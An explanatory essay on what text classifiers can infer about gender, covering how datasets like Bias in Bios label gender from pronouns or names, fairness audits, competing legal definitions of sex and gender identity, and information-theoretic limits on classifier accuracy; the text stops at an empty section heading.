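# What a classifier can know about gender from text

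## What does it mean to say that a classifier knows someone's gender?

Programs that process text often sort people by gender. Some are designed to do this, while others pick up gender in the course of another task, such as matching candidates to vacancies, and researchers then test whether men and women fare equally well. In both cases the program has only the words to use as evidence. For example, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of hiring software, includes a short, invented biography. It introduces Nancy Lee, a registered nurse with an honours degree from Lehigh University (class of 1998) and years of work in weight-loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes, and its second sentence begins with "She".

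A program could guess Nancy Lee's gender from the pronoun and first name in this biography, and perhaps from the occupation, since most nurses are women. A human reader would assume that Lee is a woman without noticing the assumption. But the biography doesn't include a statement by Lee about her gender or any information about her body or her passport, and it doesn't say who wrote it. Whether those omissions matter depends on what "gender" means and on how a program comes to have a gender category.

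### From labelled examples to a rule

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, here a text, to one of a set of categories. Developers build the classifiers discussed here from examples rather than hand-written rules. They collect many examples, attach to each the answer they want (its label), and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. They keep some examples out of training for a final test, because a program could score well on its training examples just by storing them.

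De-Arteaga and colleagues followed these steps on a large scale. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines in which a name precedes "is a" and an occupation, and gathered 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations. They used about 65% for training, 10% for tuning and 25% for the final test. The first task was to predict occupation. Given Nancy Lee's biography without its opening sentence, the program should output "nurse". The simplest version turned each biography into a row of ones and zeros, with one position for each word in the vocabulary and a 1 if the word occurred. It then applied logistic regression, a method that gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present and converts the total into a probability. In symbols, the total is s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is a one or a zero, each w is a weight found in training and b is a constant,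 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−s).

The researchers then used the same methods to predict gender. They deleted first names, gendered pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", drew 1,000 biographies of men and 1,000 of women from each of 21 occupations, and trained classifiers on them. On held-out biographies, the word-weight classifier was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When people say that a classifier "knows" gender, they usually mean only that its answers on new texts match the gender labels more often than chance would.

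A gender label is the category recorded for a person in a dataset, whatever its source. In this case the source was the pronoun in the person's biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues called the result "(likely) self-identified" gender, reasoning that people usually write their own third-person biographies or have someone who knows them do it. That assumption is sensible for most of the biographies, but it is still a guess. The method also yields only two categories, which, as the researchers acknowledged, leaves out anyone who fits neither. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), an overview of 304 papers, lists the near-universal restriction to male and female among the field's main limitations. The same restriction is common in ordinary software. In *Beyond the Boolean*, Bouma-Sims and Acar (2023) found that the code programmers posted on Reddit overwhelmingly let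 users choose only "male" or "female".

### Markers, proxies and audits

A marker is anything in a text that signals gender to a reader. "She" and "Nancy" are strong markers. Weaker ones remain when those are removed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for them by measuring which words the neural network relied on most when it predicted gender. "Women", "husband" and "mother" appeared repeatedly across runs. They also found that removing pronouns and first names made the network that predicted occupation give more weight to the word "women" in all 28 occupations. The word served as a proxy, an observed quantity used in place of one that was not recorded. The researchers concluded that deleting all such words would not have been feasible because so much of the vocabulary correlates with gender.

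The pronoun behind each gender label is also a proxy for whatever the researchers wanted to know about the person. This second proxy is easier to overlook because the classifier is scored against the labels. If a label is wrong about someone, a classifier that makes the same mistake counts as correct.

People delete gendered words largely for legal and moral reasons. Sex is a protected attribute in many countries, meaning that law or policy forbids certain unequal treatment based on it. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine "protected characteristics", and sex and gender reassignment are separate entries, as the House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* explains. An employer who uses a classifier to find candidates therefore has reason to want an audit, a test of whether a system treats groups of people differently.

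De-Arteaga and colleagues audited their occupation classifiers in two ways. The first was to compare error rates. With names and pronouns left in, the word-weight classifier correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it classified correctly, so a recruiter relying on it would have started from a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession. The second was to remove first names, swap "she" for "he" and so on, and count how often the predicted occupation changed. For the same classifier, it changed in 5.5% of biographies. Comparing error rates requires a gender label for every person, while the swap requires only words that have a counterpart. But as the researchers pointed out, the swap shows only what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other pronouns,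 not what it would predict if the subject were of the other gender.

### What the word "gender" covers

So far "gender" has meant whatever the label recorded. In ordinary use the word covers several things, which *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (US National Academies, 2022) separates for people who collect data. It defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits: genitals, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and secondary characteristics such as breasts or beards. The sex recorded at birth is usually based on the genitals, and in intersex people the traits do not all point to one sex. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. Transgender people have an identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth, and non-binary people do not identify exclusively as a man or as a woman. Gender expression is how someone signals gender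 through appearance and behaviour. The report also includes the expectations that a society attaches to the sexes, which influence perceived gender, or what other people take someone to be. Legal sex is the entry in a state's records. Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, makes a person a man or a woman.

In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, a study of programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person, Cao and Daumé (2019) distinguish several kinds of gender in language. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes for agreement and need not involve people at all. The French word for "table", for example, is feminine. A pronoun such as "she" normally refers to somebody. A word like "son" is masculine whether or not any son exists, and in "Every son loves his parents", "his" refers to no one in particular. "My cousin is a librarian" leads many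 readers to picture a woman, although the sentence has no gendered word in it. Cao and Daumé warn against treating the task of finding the pronoun that goes with a name as if it were finding out the gender of the person with that name.

The senses usually coincide, which is why one word can cover them all, but sometimes they differ. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it, though they are men in both settings. Bouma-Sims and Acar describe a non-binary employee who picked the option on a staff website that best fitted their identity. The site used the answer to choose a default profile silhouette, which did not match how the employee presented at work, where not everyone knew their gender identity.

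In Britain, a transgender woman can obtain a gender recognition certificate, which changes her sex in law "for all purposes", subject to exceptions, and amends her birth certificate. In April 2025, the UK Supreme Court held unanimously in *For Women Scotland Ltd (Appellant) v The Scottish Ministers (Respondent)* that the certificate does not make her a woman under the Equality Act, because "sex" in that Act means biological sex. The court added that she can still claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her to be a woman. Her professional biography would presumably use "she", so a dataset compiled in the manner of *Bias in Bios* would label her female. That label would match her identity and her birth certificate, but not her sex as the Act defines it.

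A recorded gender label can also be wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) concerns an Iranian refugee in Hungary whose medical certificates gave a male gender identity and a female sex at birth. Hungary had granted asylum because of the refugee's transgender identity, but its asylum register listed the refugee as female. The court ruled that a state may not demand proof of surgery before it corrects such an entry. According to Eunews, the court reasoned that "lived gender identity" is what counts for identifying a person.

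### Classifying by sex alone

Some people hold that institutions should record and use only sex, not gender identity, and some governments have legislated or issued orders accordingly. The fullest statement of this view is a US presidential order of January 2025, in the Federal Register (2025), which defines sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as a person who belongs from conception to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell. The order rejects gender identity as too subjective to provide "a meaningful basis for identification" and instructs federal agencies to remove it from their forms. Its stated reasons are that identity-based rules admit males to women's shelters and other single-sex spaces, that these rules undo protections meant for women, and that policy and science need accurate terms.

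Courts have reached similar definitions by interpreting particular statutes. The British justices reasoned that the Equality Act's provisions on pregnancy make no sense unless "woman" has a biological meaning, and that employers and service providers need groups they can identify in practice. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the US Supreme Court's majority read "sex" in Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, as biological sex, and upheld state laws that reserve girls' and women's teams for biological females. Twenty-seven states have such laws. Neither court tried to define gender in general.

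The National Academies committee took the opposite view, concluding that gender cannot be reduced to sex traits. It also found that gender is often more relevant than sex traits for monitoring discrimination, since people respond to one another socially and rarely know each other's chromosomes. It recommended that the US National Institutes of Health collect gender by default, and sex traits only when they are relevant to the question. Some legislatures have moved in the same direction. Since November 2024, Germans have been able to change their recorded gender by filing a declaration at a registry office, without a court ruling (Ellerton, 2026, *Fewer Gender Marker Changes in Hamburg, Germany*). The sex-only laws are not all secure either. In November 2026, a Montana judge suspended a state law defining sex as binary while the case continues, finding it "likely unconstitutional" (Fairbanks,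 2026, *Judge blocks enforcement of sex-definition bill*).

The dispute makes less difference to a program that reads text than one might expect. Even under the presidential order's definition, the program cannot determine a person's sex directly from a biography, because the word "she" is only indirect evidence of reproductive biology, as it is of identity.

### Whose gender?

Guessing the gender of a text's author is a different task from guessing the gender of a person it describes, though the two can be confused. A single pronoun in Nancy Lee's biography reveals her gender, but the author may be Lee herself or a man in the hospital's press office. De-Arteaga and colleagues said they could not be sure their subjects had written their own biographies, so their figures of 65.5% and 68.2% are for subjects, and apply to authors only to the extent that they did.

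In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) explicitly distinguished the gender of the speaker from that of the person spoken about, and added a third role, the person addressed. In "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" the speaker is presumably a woman and the addressee a man, so a single gender label for the whole sentence would be wrong for one of them. They trained a separate classifier for each role and also tested it on the other roles. The classifier trained on speakers identified the speaker's gender correctly 78% of the time, but the gender of the person spoken about only 47% of the time. Part of that drop may come from the training data, since the speaker data included restaurant-style reviews and film dialogue, while the data on people spoken about came largely from Wikipedia. Even so, a good score in one role is not a reason to trust the classifier in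 another.

The "speaker" label in that test recorded whether a crowdworker had rewritten a sentence from the perspective of a man or a woman, which need not have been the worker's own gender. For the training labels, Dinan and colleagues added "neutral" and "unknown" to masculine and feminine, with "unknown" meant for texts like "Hello!" that contain no clue to gender. But "neutral" covered both non-binary characters and things without a gender, such as a magic tree. The single-role classifiers also had no "unknown" option, so given "Hello!" they would have to label it masculine, feminine or neutral.

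A model's notion of gender comes from what its inputs show and what its labels record. That may not be the person's gender identity.

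## How do studies decide who counts as a man or a woman?

Researchers who study gender in text seldom ask people their gender. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP, the computer processing of human language) and noted what each one treated as evidence of gender. Of the 126 papers in their first batch, 34 used pronouns and 21 used first names. Many others used lists of gendered words such as "king" and "queen", which don't require data about actual people. Papers that needed a writer's gender mostly inferred it from a first name or a profile photo, and Devinney and colleagues found only one that used writers' own statements.

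Researchers often can't ask writers their gender, because they collect hundreds of thousands of texts from the web. They use a proxy instead, and which people are left out or put in the wrong group depends on the proxy.

### Pronouns

*Bias in Bios* takes its gender labels from pronouns alone, and researchers still use the dataset. Its biographies come from sixteen web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2018. They cover 28 occupations unevenly, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers.

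Labelling people by "he" or "she" leaves out anyone whose biography uses "they" or a newer pronoun such as "ze", and it counts a non-binary person who goes by "she" as a woman. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed duplicate biographies by matching first name, surname and occupation, so a person who changed both first name and pronoun during those years could appear twice, once under each label.

The whole audit rests on these labels. Its main measure is the true positive rate: of the people who really have an occupation, the share whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The researchers computed it separately for each gender. With Y for the true occupation, Ŷ for the predicted one and G for the gender label, the rate for gender g in occupation y is

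TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y),

and the true positive rate gap for women is TPR(female, y) − TPR(male, y). For surgeons and the word-weight classifier, that is 54.5% − 71%, or −16.5 percentage points.

Such a gap reduces women's share of a recruiter's shortlist. Of every 1,000 surgeons in the test set, 146 were women. The classifier finds 54.5% of them, about 80, and 71% of the 854 men, about 606. Women are then 80 out of 686, so their share drops from 14.6% to 11.6%. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that a group's share always drops in this way when it is the minority in an occupation and has the lower true positive rate.

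Across the 28 occupations, the gap for women correlated with women's share of the occupation at 0.85, so each gender tended to fare worst where it was rarest. Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but the correlation fell only to 0.74. The researchers also simulated a series of hiring rounds in which the people correctly identified in one round became the candidates for the next, and the minority gender's share kept shrinking.

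The pronoun swap changed 5.5% of the word-weight classifier's predictions, 4.6% of the neural network's, and 12.2% of those made by a classifier that averages word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. Some of the changes follow stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the word-weight classifier recognised as rappers only after their biographies said "he", it had first classified 14.7% as models. Of the male paralegals it recognised as paralegals only after their biographies said "she", it had first classified 7.1% as attorneys. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that to learn what the classifier would do if the subject really were of the other gender, one would also have to change everything else that goes with gender.

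The researchers had to delete the pronouns before testing whether classifiers could predict gender, because the pronouns were the labels. The classifiers still scored 65.5% to 68.2%. They could not have done this by using the fact that most nurses are women, because the sample was balanced by gender within each occupation. Biographies that say "she" must therefore differ from those that say "he" in other ways. The researchers suggested that men and women may describe themselves differently or specialise in different branches of the same occupation, but they could not separate the two explanations with their data.

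Devinney and colleagues consider pronouns among the better proxies for gender in English, especially when a study looks beyond "he" and "she", but they note that people who share a pronoun do not all share a gender. In many other languages, pronouns do not indicate gender. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025), a review of 106 papers, gives the example of Finnish, which uses "hän" for both "he" and "she". "He was timid" and "She was timid" therefore become the same sentence in Finnish, so researchers who adapted English tests that compare such pairs had to use gendered names instead.

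### What later studies made of the biographies

The original paper called its labels "(likely) self-identified" gender. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) used the same biographies in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, but they noted that nobody had collected self-identified gender, so they wrote of "she/her" and "he/him" biographies instead. Their wording is more exact because it describes only what the data contain.

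Most papers from 2026 are less careful. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes the data as 53.7% male subjects and 46.3% female. It uses the data to test concept erasure, which means altering a model's internal values so that they no longer reveal a chosen label. *MUtE* (2026), also on erasure, uses a version with 399,423 biographies and a "binary gender attribute". (The totals may differ because the original team published code that rebuilds the dataset.) *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) samples 30,000 biographies, of which "46.1% are women", to compare how 16 open language models distribute men and women across occupations. None of the three descriptions mentions that the gender labels came from pronouns, so a reader who does not check the 2019 paper could easily assume that people were asked their gender.

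The audits have changed less than the models. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) still computes true positive rate gaps, now for Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, on a reduced version of the dataset. Before any correction, the model named the right occupation for 76.4% of the "female-labeled" biographies and 69.2% of the "male-labeled" ones. Differences within single occupations could be much larger. Their root mean square, an average that ignores direction and gives large gaps extra weight, was 28.5 points, so the overall lead does not show that the model simply favours women. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which studies models trained on machine-generated text, has them choose between two related jobs, such as surgeon and dentist.

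Some uses have nothing to do with gender. For example, *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) keeps the opening sentence, which states the person's job, and tests only whether the model can repeat that job.

An unusual case is *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which needed training sets of attorneys and paralegals in which the researchers could control the link between gender and job. The original training data had 973 biographies of female paralegals and 173 of male ones. To reach 1,100 examples per job, the researchers created extra biographies by changing the gender in existing ones, so some of the biographies of male paralegals were originally about women. This is harmless for their purpose, which was to test whether a model relies on gendered wording. But an edited biography no longer describes a real person,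 so its gender label describes only the wording.

### First names

If a text has no pronoun, researchers can sometimes look up a first name from a byline or customer list. Name tools use tables of how many people with each name are recorded as male or female in a given population, and they choose the majority label. Devinney and colleagues point out that some tables count sex assigned at birth, while others count legal gender.

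*Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026), a study of academics in Britain, checks each given name against two such lists in a fixed order. It counts a name that the first list marks "mostly men" as a man's and one marked "mostly women" as a woman's. It classes ambiguous names, and anyone who publishes under initials alone, as "unknown". The paper describes its results as "name-based classifications, not observations of individual gender identity".

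Labeling a name by the gender of most people who have it always mislabels the rest. Some of these errors cancel out in totals, so Devinney and colleagues object less to using names as evidence about groups than about individuals. The errors do not cancel evenly, though. As *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* notes, "Andrea" is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English, German and Spanish, and gender-neutral first names are common in Chinese and Turkish. A study that keeps only the names it can classify with confidence will therefore tend to lose people from particular countries. Devinney and colleagues found no name list with a category for non-binary people.

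Using names also encourages researchers to treat gender as permanent. Cao and Daumé found that researchers commonly did this either by looking up names in a database or by gathering years of someone's posts and assuming that the person's current gender applied to all of them.

### Annotators and databases

Some studies have human annotators decide. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), four trained annotators judged gender from the pronouns in users' profiles, their first names and their selfies. They marked ambiguous or gender-neutral profiles "unknown" and then excluded them, leaving a final dataset of 263 users. The study used these labels as the correct answers in a test of how well AI models guess demographics. Because the test included only people whose gender had seemed clear to the annotators, a high score is no evidence of how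 the models would do with the people who were excluded.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset of fictional text, labels a sentence "male" or "female" only if the wording contains specific cues to the speaker's gender. Most of its sentences have no such cues, and they stay in the dataset without a gender label. The researchers caution against treating the two labels as a full picture of gender identity.

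An annotator's label records perceived gender. Critics of labeling people this way, including Devinney and colleagues, see a strong risk of misgendering, particularly with photographs, and add that many people's profile pictures don't show their own face. Still, perceived gender is sometimes the right thing to measure. An employer who rejects an applicant for being a woman is also acting on perceived gender, so a study of that kind of discrimination needs to know what gender the employer perceived.

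Public databases often record a person's gender without showing who decided it. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on search engines and recommender systems, describes a study of book recommendations that used author genders supplied by library professionals. It also describes a dataset of Wikipedia biographies that includes non-binary identities where that information is available. Such labels cover only people prominent enough to have a catalogue record or an article, and they are only as accurate as that entry.

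Official statistics can limit a study's gender categories even when the people in it are fictional and could have any gender. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), language models write stories about fictional workers. The study allows only "male" and "female" because it compares the stories with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which report only those two categories.

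### Self-report

The obvious way to learn someone's gender identity is to ask them. Devinney and colleagues quote with approval an earlier guideline that makes self-identification the "gold standard". A researcher who wants to know someone's sex would have to ask a different question.

Self-report is more common in research on search and recommendation than in NLP. Pinney and colleagues found 73 papers in that field from 2017 to 2021 that used gender as a variable. Labels came from self-identification in 53 of them, annotators in 16 and inference in 7, with a few papers using two methods. The difference probably has more to do with opportunity than principle, since 31 of the papers were user studies or surveys, where researchers could ask participants directly. The true count of self-identification may be lower than 53, because that figure includes public datasets for which the reviewers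 could only assume that people had declared their own gender. Self-reported labels can also be wrong, because many forms offer only two options and a non-binary person may tick "female" for lack of a better one.

Relying on what people say about themselves online raises other problems. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), which tests software that works out who wrote an anonymous text, took its gender labels from "flairs", short tags that Reddit users attach to their names. Users can lie in their flairs. A bigger problem is that some people use a given word for their gender and others use it for their sex, and researchers can't tell from the flair which was meant, so the study treats flairs as a proxy. It also needed at least 6,280 words of English comments from each user, which limited it mainly to long-term users.

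*Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025) looks for posts in which people state their gender. Most of these posts describe the writer as a cisgender (not transgender) man or woman, 5–8% as transgender and 1–2% as non-binary. The study warns against reading these shares as estimates for the population. People may well be more likely to mention their gender when they expect others to get it wrong. The study also treats a post with no such statement as missing data, so it would be wrong to count everyone who has not said "I'm non-binary" as a man or a woman.

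### How published research defines gender

Several reviews have counted how often researchers allow for more than two genders. Cao and Daumé sampled about 150 NLP papers that mention the word "gender". Of the 84 that dealt with gender as a social matter, 92.8% assumed that there are only two. Of the 18 papers on coreference (working out which words refer to the same person), one allowed for non-binary people. That one paper is the 5.6% reported in the review, which is easy to misread as a share of the whole sample.

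The most recent broad count, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), reviewed ten years of AI bias research from four major venues and found 151 papers that dealt with gender.

| Review | Papers counted | Share using only two genders |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé | 84 NLP papers on social gender | 92.8% |
| Devinney and colleagues, first batch | 126 papers on gender bias in NLP | 93.6% |
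| Devinney and colleagues, second batch | 50 papers from 2020 and 2021 | 82% |
| Pinney and colleagues | 73 papers on search and recommendation | 85% |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 papers on gender bias in AI | 91% |
| Gamboa and colleagues | 106 papers on bias in multilingual models | 68% |

Each review chose its papers differently, so the rows do not show a trend. The 68% looks low partly because only 92 of those 106 papers dealt with sexism. If every two-gender paper was among the 92, the share is 78%. The 85% leaves out four papers that acknowledged the limits of two categories but still used two. The remaining papers did not all include non-binary people. Pinney and colleagues found six papers with a further category, but it was for things such as "unisex" items and mixed groups, and no paper in their review had a category that affirmed a non-binary identity. In the multilingual review,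 17% of papers covered non-binary people and 7.5% covered transgender people.

Devinney and colleagues found some progress on trans inclusion between their two batches of papers. Only one paper in the first batch was inclusive of transgender people in both its theory and its method, while seven in the second met their test for trans-inclusive work. They found no progress on definitions, since 49.2% of the first batch and 48% of the second never explained what they meant by gender and left readers to infer it from the methods. *ProText* (2026), which introduces a test for misgendering in long texts, says that most work on gender bias is still limited to cisgender people and two gender categories.

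A study can define gender explicitly in a few words. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) gives language models texts designed to look like children's writing and asks who wrote them. It defines "gender" as the category that a model attributes to a hypothetical writer, and the possible answers are girl, boy and non-binary. Since no children wrote the texts, there is no true answer to compare with the models' answers.

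Researchers who use only two gender categories often know that they are leaving people out. Of the 138 such papers that Ghosh and Wilson counted, 114 named this as a limitation, usually explaining that the available datasets have only two labels. This helps explain why the practice persists. One paper quoted by Devinney and colleagues assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets", and any new dataset built on that assumption will restrict later studies in the same way.

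Devinney and colleagues regard using only two gender categories as a rejection of non-binary people, whatever the reason for it. That seems too strong as a general rule. A study of whether a hiring tool overlooks female surgeons compares women with men, and biographies labelled "she" and "he" are reasonable evidence for that, as long as the researchers do not claim that the tool is fair to everyone. People who define gender by sex would not see two categories as a shortcoming.

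Pinney and colleagues argue that even researchers who have only two-category data should avoid methods that cannot handle a third category, so that others can rerun the analysis when better data become available. The true positive rate gap, as De-Arteaga and colleagues define it, cannot handle a third category because it subtracts the rate for "the other gender", and with three groups there is no single other gender.

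## What can text reveal about gender identity, even in principle?

There are three reasons to doubt that a program could work out anyone's gender identity from text, even with better labels and more capable models, which can remove many of a classifier's errors. The text may contain too little information about the person. The labels may record something other than identity, so a classifier could match all of them and still be wrong about people. And a person's sincere statement may settle their gender identity, in which case an outsider's guess could agree with the statement but not correct it. These reasons are independent, and some are stronger than others.

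### How much information a text contains

A program doesn't add facts about a person by counting the words in their biography, comparing them with those in millions of other biographies or converting them into intermediate values. Information theory, the mathematical study of how much one quantity reveals about another, has a theorem to this effect called the data processing inequality.

Let G be a person's gender identity, X the text and Ĝ the classifier's guess. The classifier computes Ĝ from X and nothing else, so G can affect Ĝ only by affecting X. The theorem compares amounts of mutual information. I(A; B), the mutual information between A and B, is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero when the two are unrelated, and it is never negative. For every classifier,

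I(G; Ĝ) ≤ I(G; X).

The proof is short. The text and the guess together contain a certain amount of information about G, and there are two ways of adding it up:

I(G; X) + I(G; Ĝ | X) = I(G; Ĝ) + I(G; X | Ĝ).

The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". I(G; Ĝ | X) is zero, because someone who already has the text learns nothing more about gender identity from a guess computed from it. I(G; X | Ĝ) cannot be negative. The guess therefore cannot contain more information about gender identity than the text does.

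The same reasoning applies to every stage inside the program, including the internal values of a large language model. Training on other people's texts helps the program use more of the clues in the text being classified, for example by associating the word "husband" with one label more than the other, but it cannot add clues that the text lacks.

Mutual information is hard to relate to a test score, so it is easier to work with the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach from a given input. For a text x, let P(g | x) be the proportion of people with gender g among everyone in the population whose text is x. A classifier that answers g for that text is right about exactly this proportion of them, so its best answer is the most common gender. The ceiling is the average of these best results over all texts, counting each text by how often it occurs:

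ceiling = Σₓ P(x) × max_g P(g | x).

Suppose that 70% of the people who would write a certain sentence are women and 30% are men. A classifier that always answers "woman" will be right 70% of the time, while one that guesses at random in those proportions will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. For a message such as "Hello!", which contains no clue to gender, the highest possible accuracy is the share of the largest gender in the population.

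A classifier can reach the ceiling and still misclassify every member of a group. In the example, it misclassifies every man who writes the sentence, so its recall for those men (the share it correctly classifies as men) is zero. People of a rare gender fare worst under this rule, because "non-binary" is the best guess only for texts whose writers include more non-binary people than either women or men.

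### Ten thousand Chinese names

Nobody can calculate the ceiling for biographies directly, because almost every biography is unique and no group of people shares the same text. Names are easier because many people share them. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested five tools on 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. The names came from a public dataset that records the gender of about 30 million individual shareholders in companies registered in China, so the researchers knew what share of the shareholders with each name were recorded as women.

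They kept names with at least ten bearers and drew 2,500 from each of four bands, ranging from names that belong almost entirely to men to names that belong almost entirely to women. If 65% of a name's bearers are women, no tool that receives only the name can be right about more than 65% of them. The average maximum accuracy over all 10,000 names was 79.7%.

The next table shows how the ceiling varies with ambiguity and how three of the tools compare with it. Genderize.io looks up names in records from many countries. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are language models, which received the name, a country code and an instruction to answer "Male", "Female" or "Unknown". Each tool's accuracy figures cover only the names it labelled.

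| Share of bearers with the name's majority gender | Names | Ceiling | Genderize.io | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 1,496 | 55.5% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 52.0% |
| 60–80% | 3,504 | 71.1% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 60.8% |
| Over 80% | 5,000 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 89.8% |

On the most ambiguous names, all five tools scored between 50.9% and 52.0%, little better than chance. Even the best possible tool would have reached only 55.5%, so a stronger model could gain only a few points. There was more to gain on the clearer names, but the language models had already gained most of it.

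The models also left most names unlabelled, with Haiku answering "Unknown" for 91.8% and Gemini for 71.6%. The names they did label tended to be less ambiguous, with a ceiling of 85.6% for Haiku and 84.0% for Gemini. A tool can improve its score by leaving out hard cases, but this doesn't make it any better at classifying the people it leaves out. In a trial on 200 names, Pipal and colleagues reworded the request to ask which gender a name is more commonly associated with. Haiku then labelled every name instead of 8% of them, and its agreement with the majority gender fell from 94% to 55%.

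The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous names, so the 79.7% figure does not describe Chinese people in general. It does not apply to other populations either. In a separate sample of authors cited in political science journals, most of them Western, each tool agreed with a human coder on the gender of at least 97% of the authors both had classified. The coder judged perceived gender from public profiles, but such high agreement suggests that these names are much less ambiguous.

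Different Chinese characters can have the same Pinyin spelling, so a dataset that converts names to Pinyin may merge a mostly male name with a mostly female one. The conversion is a form of data processing, so by the theorem no later step can recover the information it discards. A tool that received the original characters would have a ceiling at least as high, and probably higher.

The shareholder records also have only two gender categories, and the recorded gender may not match how a shareholder identifies. The 79.7% figure is therefore the highest accuracy a tool could reach in predicting recorded gender, which is different from gender identity.

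### What a classifier learns from its labels

The word-weight classifier in *Bias in Bios* turns a biography into a probability. It is easy to read this as the probability that the subject is a woman, but training does not aim at that. In a typical method, the procedure penalises the classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label, so that confident mistakes cost most. Suppose that, among biographies with the same wording, a share p has the label "female", and that the classifier gives this label the probability q. The average penalty is

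−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0, so q = p. More data and a more flexible model bring q closer to p, but p is a share of labels, and it is also the share of women only if the labels record who is a woman.

The link between labels and identities, with L for the label, is

P(L = female | x) = Σ_g P(L = female | g, x) × P(g | x).

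A classifier trained on labeled text estimates the probability of the label "female" given the text. A researcher interested in identity wants the probability of each gender given the text. To calculate that from the classifier's estimate, the researcher needs to know how often people of each identity receive the label "female", which they can't learn from a dataset that contains only labels.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, 1,000 people have one professional biography each. Of these people, 490 are women, 490 are men and 20 are non-binary. Every woman's biography uses "she" and every man's uses "he". Of the non-binary people's biographies, 14 use "he" or "she" and 6 use "they". A researcher who labels people by "he" and "she" drops the 6 people described as "they" and keeps the other 994.

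Suppose a classifier matches every label. Its measured accuracy is 100%, but it matches the identity of only 980 of the 994 people, or 98.6%, and of none of the 14 non-binary people. The test cannot detect these 14 errors, because the labels contain the same errors. A second classifier that correctly identified all 14 as non-binary would match everyone's identity but score only 98.6% on the labels, so a researcher who compared the two by their scores would pick the worse one.

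Non-binary scientists have complained of these outcomes. Strauss, Borges and colleagues (2020), in *Nonbinary Systems*, examined studies of gender equity in planetary science and found that most assigned people a gender from their first names, sometimes adding photos or pronouns from public records. They wrote that there is "no acceptable outcome" for non-binary people, since researchers either put them in one of two categories or discard them as impossible to classify. Strauss and colleagues oppose collecting gender data by any means other than voluntary self-identification.

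They also object to researchers excluding non-binary people as too few to matter statistically. In the surveys of space scientists they cite, the non-binary share ranges from 0.5% to 13%. If it were 13% in the invented case, with pronouns divided in the same way, the classifier would match the identity of 870 out of 961 people, or about 90.5%. When the non-binary group is small, the failure barely affects the overall figure, but recall for that group is zero whatever its size. In a real survey of 19,924 scholars that Pipal and colleagues cite, every name-based tool likewise misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

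Self-reported labels with enough options would remove this obstacle. A classifier trained on them would estimate the probability that a person reports each gender, and researchers could also use them to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values. The accuracy ceiling would remain. If the researcher in the invented case kept all 1,000 people and used their self-reports, a classifier that received only the pronoun could classify 986 of them correctly: the women, the men and the 6 non-binary people with "they". It would misclassify the other 14, because nearly everyone whose biography says "she" is a woman and nearly everyone whose biography says "he" is a man.

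Further clues in the text might help, but only if they are strong. There are 490 women and 20 non-binary people, so "non-binary" is a better guess than "woman" only if the text is more than 24.5 times as common among non-binary people as among women. The same goes for men. A modest difference in topic or style is too weak to meet this standard, though the pronoun "they" does.

A developer could find more non-binary people by accepting weaker evidence, but the classifier would then misclassify more men and women. Suppose a phrase appears in the biographies of 7 of those 14 non-binary people and 5% of the men and women. A classifier that treated the phrase as a sign of being non-binary would find the 7 but misclassify 49 men and women.

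### When a person's own word decides

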